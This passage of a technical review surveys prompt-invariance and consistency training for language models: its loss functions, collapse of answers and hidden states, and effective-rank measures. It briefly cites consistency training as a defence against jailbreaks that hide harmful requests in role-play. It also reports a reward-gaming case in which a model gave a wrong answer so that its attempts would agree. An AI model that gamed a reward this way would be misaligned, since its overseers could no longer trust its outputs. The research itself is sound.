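# Representational collapse and lost sensitivity from training language models to ignore prompt wording

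## What prompt-invariance training asks of a model

Prompt-invariance training is a family of methods for making a language model respond in the same way to different wordings of one request. A model's responses often depend on details that the user regards as irrelevant, such as a synonym or a remark about which answer the user expects. Training can make the responses more consistent either by teaching the model to disregard these details or by removing information that it needs, and a measure of consistency alone cannot distinguish the two.

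Rewording a word-count instruction can make models much less likely to follow it. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for answers of a fixed length and used a program to count the words. "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right length 49.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% for "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N." The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched off for GPT-5.5. Accuracy also fell without negative phrasing. In a follow-up with nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end did 18.2 points worse than the original.

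Average scores can hide a model's sensitivity to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions and filtered out paraphrases that had drifted in meaning. Average accuracy mostly moved by five points or less, because questions lost under one wording offset questions gained under another. Yet for some models, up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. The 13 models tested are now fairly old. For the strongest, GPT-4.1, the share was about 30% on short factual questions and 8% on competition mathematics. Wording also affects results on open-ended tasks. In *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how novel models' imagined alien organisms are, the correlation between model rankings under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, though with ten responses per wording some of that spread is chance.

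### The parts of a model that the training touches

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of numbers. Each layer in turn revises these vectors, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Within a layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens using weights that sum to one, and several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights. A small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. Because attention carries information forward, a remark at the start of a prompt can change the hidden state of every token after it, even if the later words stay the same.

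Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, adjusting its weights to lower a number called the loss. Much of the work here uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product *BA* of two thin matrices to each original weight matrix *W*. Training changes only *A* and *B*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

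### The general objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, wrote down a form that covers nearly all of these methods. With lightly changed notation it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,v_1,\,v_2}\Big[\,d\big(f_\theta(x,v_1),\;f_\theta(x,v_2)\big)\Big].$$

Here *x* is a request, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are two prompt variants of it, *f* is something we can measure in a model with weights θ, and *d* is a distance. The loss is the average distance between the values of *f* on the two variants. An invariance objective is any loss that penalises such differences, and consistency training is training with one. The formula leaves four choices open, and most of the later disagreements are about those choices.

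Anyone training a model to ignore prompt wording has to decide which prompts count as variants of each other. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs made up of a clean prompt and a wrapped version of it. For sycophancy, the clean prompt might be "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4." and the wrapped prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of it. For jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request and the wrapped prompt hides the same request in, say, a role-play. Other researchers use sets of paraphrases or templates in which no version has priority.

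The formula does not test whether two variants deserve the same response. The trainer must judge this, which is harder than it looks. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) needed groups of templates that assign the same expected response to every example in a dataset. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset with ten usable templates, no two templates met this condition.

Prompt-invariance training also requires choosing what to compare (the probabilities of output tokens, the hidden states or the attention weights) and a distance that suits it. The last choice is whether to adjust the model's behaviour on both variants or only one. The symmetric version adjusts both, and they can converge on any shared result. In the other version, a frozen copy of the original model, usually reading the clean prompt, supplies a target, and only the behaviour on the other variant has to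 change. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gets its frozen reference without a second copy of the model by running the clean prompt with the LoRA adapter off.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend optimising an ordinary task loss alongside the invariance objective, with a weight λ to balance the two, partly to exclude trivial solutions.

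### The losses

**Output distributions.** PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning) asks that the model's predictions agree across variants. In Sadrieh's version, the model reads each variant followed by the reference answer, and one averages its next-token probabilities over the tokens of that answer. Call the result $\bar p_l$ for variant *l*. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPCL}}=\lambda\;\underset{l<l'}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\mathrm{JS}(\bar p_l\,\|\,\bar p_{l'}),\qquad \mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\quad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

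KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only when the two distributions match. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure based on KL. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.3 under another. The JS divergence is about 0.21, against a maximum of 0.69. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 under both wordings, the divergence is zero, whichever answer is right. PPCL therefore keeps the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the correct response, and adds the JS term to it.

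**Copying the clean-prompt response.** Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, needs no reference answers. As Irpan and colleagues run it, the model with its initial weights $\theta_0$ first writes a response *y* to each clean prompt. One pass of fine-tuning then raises the probability of that same response after the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,p_{\text{wrapped}}\big),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid p_{\text{clean}}).$$

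The target responses have to come from the model being trained. Responses from an older model would fit the same formula, but the model would then be learning to imitate another system, including whatever that system did worse. Because the targets are the model's own responses to clean prompts, BCT also trains it to repeat any mistakes in them.

**Matching internal states.** Irpan and colleagues' second method, activation consistency training (ACT), grew out of an experiment in which they overwrote the hidden states of a wrapped-prompt run with those from a clean-prompt run. ACT trains the model to produce the clean hidden states by itself. If $h_{\theta,t,\ell}(p)$ is the hidden state at token *t* and layer ℓ, the loss is

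$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|\,h_{\theta,t,\ell}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The "sg" (stop-gradient) treats the clean side as a constant, so training cannot lower the loss by changing it. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens in the longest ending that the two prompts share. In the arithmetic example, that ending is the question itself, which follows the remark about answer A. If the wrapper comes at the end of the prompt, the shared ending is much shorter, possibly just the end-of-sequence token.

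Gautam and colleagues moved the comparison elsewhere in the layer. Their MLPCT takes the vector *h* inside the MLP, just before the network projects it back to the size of a hidden state, and uses cosine distance. With a tilde for the wrapped prompt,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\left[1-\frac{\tilde h_t^{(\ell)}\cdot h_t^{(\ell)}}{\|\tilde h_t^{(\ell)}\|\,\|h_t^{(\ell)}\|}\right].$$

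Cosine distance depends on direction alone: doubling the length of a vector costs nothing here, while under ACT's squared distance it would. The adapters in this set-up sit only on the attention matrices and the MLP weights stay fixed, so the model can lower the loss only by changing what attention delivers to the MLP. AttCT goes to the attention weights directly. Each head *k*, at each token, has a probability distribution *A* over the tokens it draws from, and the loss is

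$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\ell,k,t}\Big[\mathrm{JS}\big(A^{(\ell,k)}_{t,\text{clean}}\,\|\,A^{(\ell,k)}_{t,\text{wrapped}}\big)\Big].$$

Both methods compare only tokens that the clean and wrapped prompts have in common.

**Contrastive losses.** All the formulas so far pull things together. CoIN (contrastive instruction tuning) also pushes things apart. In Sadrieh's implementation it works on groups of four prompts: an anchor with hidden state *h*, the same example in another template (*h*⁺), and two prompts built from a different example with a different right answer (*h*⁻), one of them in the anchor's own template. With "sim" for cosine similarity and a temperature τ that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity,

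$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoIN}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau)+\sum_{h^-}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h,h^-)/\tau)}.$$

To lower the loss, the model has to place the two wordings of one example closer together than two different examples that share a wording. If all four hidden states are identical, the fraction is one third and the loss is log 3, well above its minimum. The original method takes *h* at the last token of the answer, and Sadrieh also tried the last token of the prompt. As with PPCL, the term is added to cross-entropy on correct responses.

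**On-policy training.** BCT writes its targets once, before training starts, and by the end the model may be producing quite different text from what it trained on. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, propose instead to score whatever the model currently writes. In OPCT, the model in training (the student, $\pi_\theta$) samples a response *y* to the wrapped prompt $\tilde x$. A frozen reference (the teacher, $\pi_T$) reads the clean prompt *x* and assigns a probability to each token of that same response. The per-token signal is

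$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log \pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x).$$

The average of δ over the student's own samples is the reverse KL divergence, called "reverse" because the student generates the samples and the teacher only scores them. Suppose the wrapped prompt contains an insistent claim that the answer is C. The student assigns C a probability of 0.6, and the teacher, which sees the prompt without that claim, assigns it 0.1. When the student writes C, δ is log 6, about 1.8, and the update makes C less likely.

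Han and colleagues also run the method with the extra text in the teacher's prompt instead of the student's. The text is a relevant safety fact, and the student learns to recall it without being shown it. The loss is unchanged, but the student is no longer learning to ignore part of its prompt, so this use falls mostly outside the question of lost sensitivity.

### Two errors, one of which the objective measures

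Pres and colleagues call a model *f* invariant to a change *g* of the prompt if $f(g(x))=f(x)$ for every *x*. They pair invariance with equivariance, $f(g(x))=g'(f(x))$, where a change in the input should produce a corresponding change in the output. A useful model needs both, for different changes, so it can fail in two ways. It fails at invariance if it changes its answer when it should not, as the word-counting models did. It is over-invariant if it gives the same answer even though the right answer has changed. The opposite of over-invariance is sensitivity, which means that the response changes when the right response does.

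An invented example shows why the distinction matters for training. A shop accepts returns within 30 days. Customers ask whether they can return purchases made 20 or 40 days ago, and each question comes in two wordings. Model A says yes to all four questions. Model B answers three of the four correctly.

| | "Can I still return it?" | "Is a return possible?" |
|---|---|---|
| Bought 20 days ago (right answer: yes) | A: yes; B: yes | A: yes; B: yes |
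| Bought 40 days ago (right answer: no) | A: yes; B: no | A: yes; B: yes |

The wording changes across each row, and the facts change down each column. Model A never changes its answer within a row, so it is perfectly invariant to wording, while model B is consistent in only one of the two rows. When the facts change, model A fails in both columns and model B gets one right. Model B is also more accurate, with three correct answers to model A's two. An invariance objective applied to the rows would still score model A higher, because it doesn't compare answers within columns.

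Correcting the robustness measure for wrong answers does not necessarily help. Sadrieh notes that a model's scores have zero variance across wordings when it is wrong under all of them, and so also computes the variance over only the "solvable" examples, those the model gets right under at least one wording. Model A still gets a perfect robustness score, because its 40-day row is excluded and its 20-day row has no variance. Model B scores worse because both its rows are included and one contains a wrong answer. Sadrieh also reports accuracy, which does distinguish the two models if the test includes purchases on both sides of the limit.

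A frozen reference model only partly prevents the trained model from giving the same answer to every question. If the original model answered "no" to the plain 40-day question, BCT sets "no" as the target for every wrapped version of it, so a fixed "yes" increases the loss. This protection covers only the requests the trainer collected and the distinctions the original model already made. It also depends on the wrappers being irrelevant to the answer. Suppose the clean prompt is the 20-day question and the wrapper appends "Sorry, I misread the receipt, it was 40 days." This has the same form as any other remark added to a request. If the trainer's procedure for generating wrappers lets it through, the model will be trained to keep answering "yes".

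## Collapse of answers: agreement that carries no information

Some methods train on unlabelled questions without a frozen reference and penalise only disagreement between prompt variants. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever the model's output does not depend on the wording, so model A from the returns example, which says yes to everything, has zero loss.

The constant answer is also easy to reach. The model in the earlier example gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.3 under another, for a JS divergence of 0.21. The log-odds of "yes", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 2.2 and −0.8. Adding 5 to both keeps them 3 apart but raises the probabilities to 0.999 and 0.985, which reduces the divergence to 0.004. A large enough shift towards "yes" makes the divergence small for every question at once, whereas learning the right answers takes different changes for different questions.

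Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report this collapse in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images and text, on paraphrased yes/no questions about chest X-rays. At first the only loss was the KL divergence between the model's answers to two paraphrases, averaged over both directions. Within one pass through the training data, the model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed, and its accuracy fell to chance.

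Adding an equally weighted cross-entropy loss on the correct answers prevented the collapse. On 158 test questions, the share of answers that flipped between paraphrases fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. But this requires labelled answers, which unsupervised methods are supposed to do without.

### Swarm distillation

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tried to make agreement work without labels. They started from T0, a language model trained on many tasks written as prompts, and wanted to raise its accuracy on tasks it had not seen. For each task they had unlabelled examples and between 4 and 15 templates. Earlier work by Elazar and colleagues had combined an agreement loss with a supervised one, but swarm distillation uses agreement alone:

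$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swarm}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim \mathrm{sg}(p_\theta(\cdot\mid r_i(x)))}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid r_j(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is example *x* written in template *i*. The model answers under template *i*, and training raises the probability of that answer under template *j*. Each template acts as teacher in some pairs and as student in others. The stop-gradient holds the teacher's answer fixed only within a single update. The next update computes its targets from the updated model, so if the model drifts towards one label, its targets drift too.

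Zhou and colleagues recognised the trivial solution and took three precautions. They used the stop-gradient because earlier research had found that it makes collapse less likely. They also trained only a LoRA adapter of rank 1, about 1.7 million numbers in a model of 3 billion. In preliminary runs LoRA collapsed less often than training all the weights, but on some datasets the model still learned well for a while and then collapsed. So they also looked for a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the collapse. They could not use the training loss to find it, because the loss is lowest after the collapse.

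The ablation removes LoRA and checkpoint selection in turn, which shows roughly how much each mattered. The task in RTE and CB is to decide whether one text follows from another. In COPA and Story Cloze it is to choose the better continuation, in WSC to identify what a pronoun refers to, and in WiC to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Accuracy, % | RTE | CB | COPA | Story Cloze | WSC | WiC |
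|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B before training | 64.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 86.5 | 69.2 | 50.3 |
| All weights, no selection | 59.6 | 8.9 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 50.0 |
| LoRA, no selection | 54.0 | 44.6 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 36.5 | 50.0 |
| All weights, with selection | 75.8 | 35.7 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 71.2 | 54.6 |
| LoRA, with selection | 75.2 | 47.6 | 82.7 | 87.3 | 58.3 | 55.4 |

When all weights were trained and no selection was used, the model collapsed on almost all of the eleven datasets. LoRA alone prevented this on COPA and Story Cloze but not on WSC, where accuracy was 36.5% with or without it. WSC has two labels, so if a model scores 36.5% by always giving one of them, it would score 63.5% by always giving the other, which is higher than the complete method's 58.3%.

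### Agreement beyond chance

Zhou and colleagues chose their checkpoints with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic originally meant for judging how well human raters agree. It compares the agreement between templates with the agreement to be expected if each template picked labels at random, in the proportions the model uses overall. With *N* examples, *K* templates, and $n_{ij}$ for the number of templates that give example *i* the label *j*,

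$$\bar P=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{K(K-1)},\qquad \bar P_e=\sum_j q_j^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},$$

where $q_j$ is label *j*'s share of all the predictions. $\bar P$ is raw agreement, the chance that two templates picked at random give an example the same label. If eight of ten templates answer "yes" and two answer "no", 58 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, so that example contributes 0.64.

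Suppose a model uses two labels equally often and its raw agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Now suppose that 98% of its predictions are "yes". Chance agreement rises to 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961, so even a raw agreement as high as 0.961 gives a kappa of 0. At full collapse, raw and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Zhou and colleagues found that kappa always fell steadily as a model collapsed, so they kept the checkpoint from just before the fall began.

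However, kappa can be perfect even when a model gives almost every question the same answer. If a model answers "yes" to 99 questions and "no" to one, and each question gets the same answer under every wording, then raw agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.980, and kappa is 1. Kappa penalises a dominant label only when there is some disagreement between wordings. It also does not measure whether the answers are correct.

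### What swarm distillation gained and lost

With LoRA and checkpoint selection, T0-3B's ensemble accuracy, based on its average predictions over all templates, rose on 9 of the 11 datasets, including from 64.6% to 75.2% on RTE. Zhou and colleagues also ran a control in which each template learned only from its own predictions. The control gained only 0.3 points on RTE, so agreement between templates accounted for the improvement there. On COPA, the control gained 4.3 points and swarm distillation gained 4.7, so agreement added very little.

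On WSC, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3% while kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462, so the templates agreed much more even though their answers were worse. The reverse happened on the first round of ANLI, which also tests whether one text follows from another. Accuracy there rose from 34.6% to 38.4% while kappa fell from 0.221 to 0.145.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the WSC result to a badly chosen checkpoint. Accuracy had improved in the middle of training, and swarm distillation beat T0-3B on all eleven datasets when they used the most accurate checkpoint for each. Their explanation seems right, and the 71.2% from training all the weights supports it. But finding the most accurate checkpoint requires labels. They also picked it using the same examples on which they reported accuracy, only 104 of them for WSC, which inflates the reported accuracy. Without labels, they had to rely on kappa,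 which led them to choose the wrong checkpoint on WSC.

Two years later Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tried swarm distillation on open-ended requests, which have no short list of labels. They trained three Llama-2 chat models on paraphrases of 10,000 prompts, using LoRA and stopping when a consistency measure began to worsen. They tested each model on eleven wordings of every request. A GPT-4 model compared the responses with its own, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the Llama model won, weighted by the judge's confidence.

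| Change in score after training | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across wordings | −0.60 | −1.95 | −0.78 |
| Average over wordings | −0.21 | −1.88 | −2.74 |
| Best wording | −3.27 | −4.27 | −4.71 |
| Worst wording | −1.53 | +1.16 | −1.39 |

All three models became more consistent, but their average performance fell. The gap between the best and worst wordings narrowed mostly because the best wordings lost three to five points. The worst wordings improved only for the 13B model. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models over-fitted to their own outputs, which may be worse than their original training data. They did not test that explanation, and the changes in the average are small enough that repeated runs would be useful.

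Averaging the model's next-token probabilities over all the paraphrases as it wrote also made its responses consistent without any training, so each request got one response whichever wording the user chose. The 70B model scored 31.4 this way, compared with an average of 29.2 and a worst-wording score of 9.4 before. The 13B model scored only 17.3, down from an average of 24.0. The method also multiplies the computation needed for every response.

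### Majority votes as labels

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, blame the losses on what swarm distillation averages. They prove that, for a given set of teacher predictions, its loss pulls every wording towards the mean of all of them. If *K* wordings give the distributions $q_1,\dots,q_K$ with mean $\bar q$, then for a student distribution *p*

$$\frac1K\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)+\text{a term that does not depend on }p.$$

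Suppose three wordings give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Swarm distillation pulls all three towards 0.6, so the outlier drags down the two confident predictions. Flip-Flop Consistency (F²C) instead takes a vote. If more than half of the *V* wordings choose the same label $c^\star$, that label becomes the training target, or pseudo-label, for all of them. If there is no such majority, the example contributes nothing. The loss for an example with a majority is

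$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F}^2\text{C}}=-\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p_v(c^\star)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\{q_t\}_{t\in T}\big)\;+\;\frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_s\,\|\,\bar q_T\big).$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the pseudo-label. For the other two terms, the method ranks the majority's wordings by how far the model prefers $c^\star$ to its next-best label. The few most confident wordings form *T*, and all others go into *S*, including the less confident members of the majority. Each *q* is the model's distribution over the whole vocabulary when it gives the majority answer. The second term draws the distributions in *T* together, and the third pulls those in *S* towards the average of *T*, $\bar q_T$. In the example, with the first two wordings in *T*, the third wording moves towards 0.85. The weight *w* increases with the gap in confidence between *T*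 and *S*. When all the wordings agree confidently, *T* contains all of them and the third term drops out.

Hejabi and colleagues tested F²C on the same eleven datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They reported raw agreement instead of kappa, because kappa can be low even for a good model when one label is much more common in the data. They also reported F1, which combines the share of answers with a given label that are correct and the share of that label's examples that the model finds. On average, F²C raised agreement by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9. When they reran swarm distillation, it raised F1 by 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, F²C raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

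Nearly all of the benefit comes from the vote. Cross-entropy on the pseudo-labels alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, so the two extra terms added about half a point of F1 and nothing to average agreement. F1 also rose in 74 of 80 pairings when Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another, which would be unlikely if the model had merely settled on one label.

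F²C is not entirely label-free, because Hejabi and colleagues chose checkpoints by F1 on labelled validation data. Zhou and colleagues chose theirs without labels, and on WSC their method failed at this step. The comparison between the two papers' results therefore favours F²C more than it appears to.

The vote did not help Qwen on the CB, WSC or WiC datasets. The table compares pseudo-label quality on validation examples before training with the effect of training, measured on test examples.

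| | CB | WSC | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a majority, % | 78.6 | 91.6 | 99.6 |
| F1 of the majority labels | 35.8 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| Agreement, before → after | 46.7 → 50.3 | 74.3 → 75.2 | 85.0 → 87.0 |
| F1, before → after | 31.7 → 31.8 | 42.4 → 41.7 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

WiC is the clearest case. Before any consistency training, Qwen's answers agreed across wordings 85% of the time but were close to uninformative. An F1 of 1.2 out of 100 means that the majority answer missed nearly every case of the label being scored. The rule that skips examples without a majority could not help, because it skipped only 0.4% of them. Training then made the answers slightly more uniform and slightly worse.

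These changes are small, and CB and WSC have only 56 and 95 test examples, so one shouldn't make much of any single figure. Nor does a weak starting point always doom the method: Llama's F1 on WSC rose from 44.7 to 54.6. Still, F²C rests on the assumption that the majority is usually right, and it has no way to check this without labels. (It also assumes that there is one right answer to vote for, which an ambiguous request may not have.)

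### Majority votes as rewards

Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem even with a single wording. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers one question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. The proof covers one question at a time, so the answers could still differ between questions. But the model uses the same weights for every question, and it can earn the full reward by learning to give the same answer to all of them.

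In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-3B at first improved on science questions when trained with a majority-vote reward, but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Of the models tested, only one with extra mathematical pre-training made lasting gains from the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that gave a wrong "0" as its final answer because all its attempts would then agree.

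*Co-rewarding* proposes a remedy that includes agreement across rephrased questions, and in the example shown it led to the correct answer. But a model that answers "0" to everything would also agree across rephrasings. Rephrasing doesn't lower the reward for this constant answer, so if it helps, it must do so by making the constant answer harder to reach during training.

Another approach gives the model a bonus for rare answers. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), whether this works can depend on where the bonus is added. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A fixed bonus prevents collapse if it is added before the division, but not after. This is probably because a small bonus added afterwards does little to offset the penalty for disagreeing.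 If one answer in a hundred disagrees with the majority, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the division turns its reward, which is 0.99 below the mean, into a penalty of about 10.

Varied responses can still be poorly reasoned. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight maths problems with correct rewards, Llama's responses stayed more varied than Qwen's, but Llama generalised less well to new problems. Many of its correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them.

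## Collapse of hidden states: how it arises and whether it has been seen

A model can answer "yes" to every question while its hidden states stay as varied as before, because the choice between "yes" and "no" depends on the difference between two scores, which depends on a single direction in the space of hidden states. When Sadanandan and Behzadan's medical model settled on "Yes", its hidden states may still have contained as much information about the X-rays as before. Collapse of the hidden states themselves would be more serious, because later layers can use only what those states contain.

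In complete collapse, every input produces the same hidden state. In dimensional collapse, the states still differ, but only along a few directions. For example, a model that reads restaurant reviews might still separate good reviews from bad ones but lose information about price and noise. Complete collapse is easy to detect because the variance of the hidden states is zero, but detecting dimensional collapse requires counting the directions along which the states vary.

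### Effective rank

The usual count starts from the hidden states that a model computes for many inputs, all taken at the same layer and at a comparable token. Their covariance matrix Σ has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share of the variance, and effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

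$$\operatorname{erank}(\Sigma)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

Four equal eigenvalues have shares of 0.25 each, an entropy of ln 4 and an effective rank of 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168 and the effective rank about 1.18. The ordinary rank of the matrix is 4 in both cases, since no eigenvalue is zero.

Effective rank depends only on each direction's share of the variance, so it can fall even when no direction loses variance. If the variance along one of four equal directions grows 97-fold, effective rank drops from 4 to 1.18, although the other three keep the same variance. If all the states instead shrink towards one point at the same rate, effective rank doesn't change until they coincide, when it becomes undefined. It therefore needs the total variance reported beside it. It also needs a large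 sample, because it can't exceed the number of inputs. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement at about 10,000 samples and uses 15,000 text sequences.

### What a constant state costs

Write $h_{i,v}$ for the hidden state that the model computes for request *i* in variant *v*. A symmetric loss compares two variants of the same request:

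$$\mathcal L_{\text{sym}}=\mathbb E_{i,v,v'}\,\|h_{i,v}-h_{i,v'}\|^2.$$

If every hidden state equals the same vector *c*, this loss is zero, its lowest possible value. Complete collapse therefore minimizes it, just as giving the same answer to every prompt minimizes a loss on outputs.

Now replace one side with a frozen reference. Let $r_i$ be the original model's hidden state for the clean prompt of request *i*, and $\bar r$ the average of these over all requests. A constant state *c* gives

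$$\mathbb E_i\,\|c-r_i\|^2=\|c-\bar r\|^2+\mathbb E_i\,\|r_i-\bar r\|^2.$$

The best constant is $\bar r$, which makes the first term zero. The second term is the total variance of the reference states, and no choice of *c* reduces it. If hidden states were single numbers and two requests had reference states of 2 and 6, the best constant would be 4, with a loss of 4. A model that reproduced the reference states would have a loss of zero. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, prove the same kind of bound for models that predict the masked parts of an image. They show that if a network's output ignores the visible parts, its error is at least as large as the variance in the targets that position alone doesn't explain.

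The bound depends on the reference staying fixed. If the reference is a copy that follows the model during training, its variance can shrink along with the model's, and the penalty for a constant state can shrink too.

Partial collapse produces a much smaller loss than complete collapse. If a model reproduces the reference along its *k* largest directions and ignores the rest, the loss is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. If four directions account for 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the variance, keeping only the first loses 3% of it. But the small directions can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest directions of two models' representations and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5% and OLMo-2-7B's from 97.0% to 15.5%. Removing the largest directions instead made little difference.

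This is a weakness of squared distance, which weights each direction by its variance, regardless of how the model uses it. ACT uses this distance. It doesn't push a model to discard low-variance directions, since keeping them lowers the loss slightly. But if something else in training removed them, ACT would counteract this only weakly, and its loss would barely rise.

### Differences between requests and differences between wordings

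Hidden states vary for two reasons: the requests differ, and so do the wordings of each request. If $\mu_i$ is the average hidden state of request *i* over its variants, the law of total variance gives

$$\Sigma=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_i(\mu_i)}_{\Sigma_{\text{req}}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_i\big[\operatorname{Cov}_v(h_{i,v})\big]}_{\Sigma_{\text{word}}}.$$

For two variants drawn independently, the symmetric loss is twice the total variance in $\Sigma_{\text{word}}$. It doesn't contain $\Sigma_{\text{req}}$ at all, so training can destroy the differences between requests at no cost. It can also lower the loss by shrinking everything: dividing every hidden state by ten divides the loss by a hundred, with wording and content in the same proportion as before. The loss against a frozen reference splits differently:

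$$\mathbb E_{i,v}\,\|h_{i,v}-r_i\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{\text{word}}+\mathbb E_i\,\|\mu_i-r_i\|^2.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues. The first term again penalises differences between wordings. The second term protects the differences between requests by penalising any movement of a request's average state away from its reference.

Ideal invariance would reduce $\Sigma_{\text{word}}$ to zero and leave $\Sigma_{\text{req}}$ unchanged. Whether this lowers effective rank depends on which directions varied with the wording. Each of the three invented cases below has four directions, and in each case training removes only the effect of wording.

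| Where the wording varies | Variance between requests | Variance between wordings | Effective rank before | Effective rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In directions of its own | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| In the same directions as the requests, equally | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mostly in one direction | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 96, 0, 0, 0 | 1.18 | 4 |

Successful training could therefore halve effective rank or more than triple it. A better test is to average each request's states over its variants, then compute the effective rank of $\Sigma_{\text{req}}$. If that rank fell and no single direction had grown enough to explain the fall, it would mean that the model had begun to merge different requests.

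High total rank doesn't guarantee that the states carry information about the input either. Dinh and Vo construct a case in which the states have equal variance in every direction, the highest effective rank possible, but carry almost no information about the input because all of the variance is noise.

### Ways to prevent collapse

Researchers encountered this problem in image models trained without labels before it came up in prompt training. They trained the models to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same picture, which a model can do perfectly by producing the same vector for every picture.

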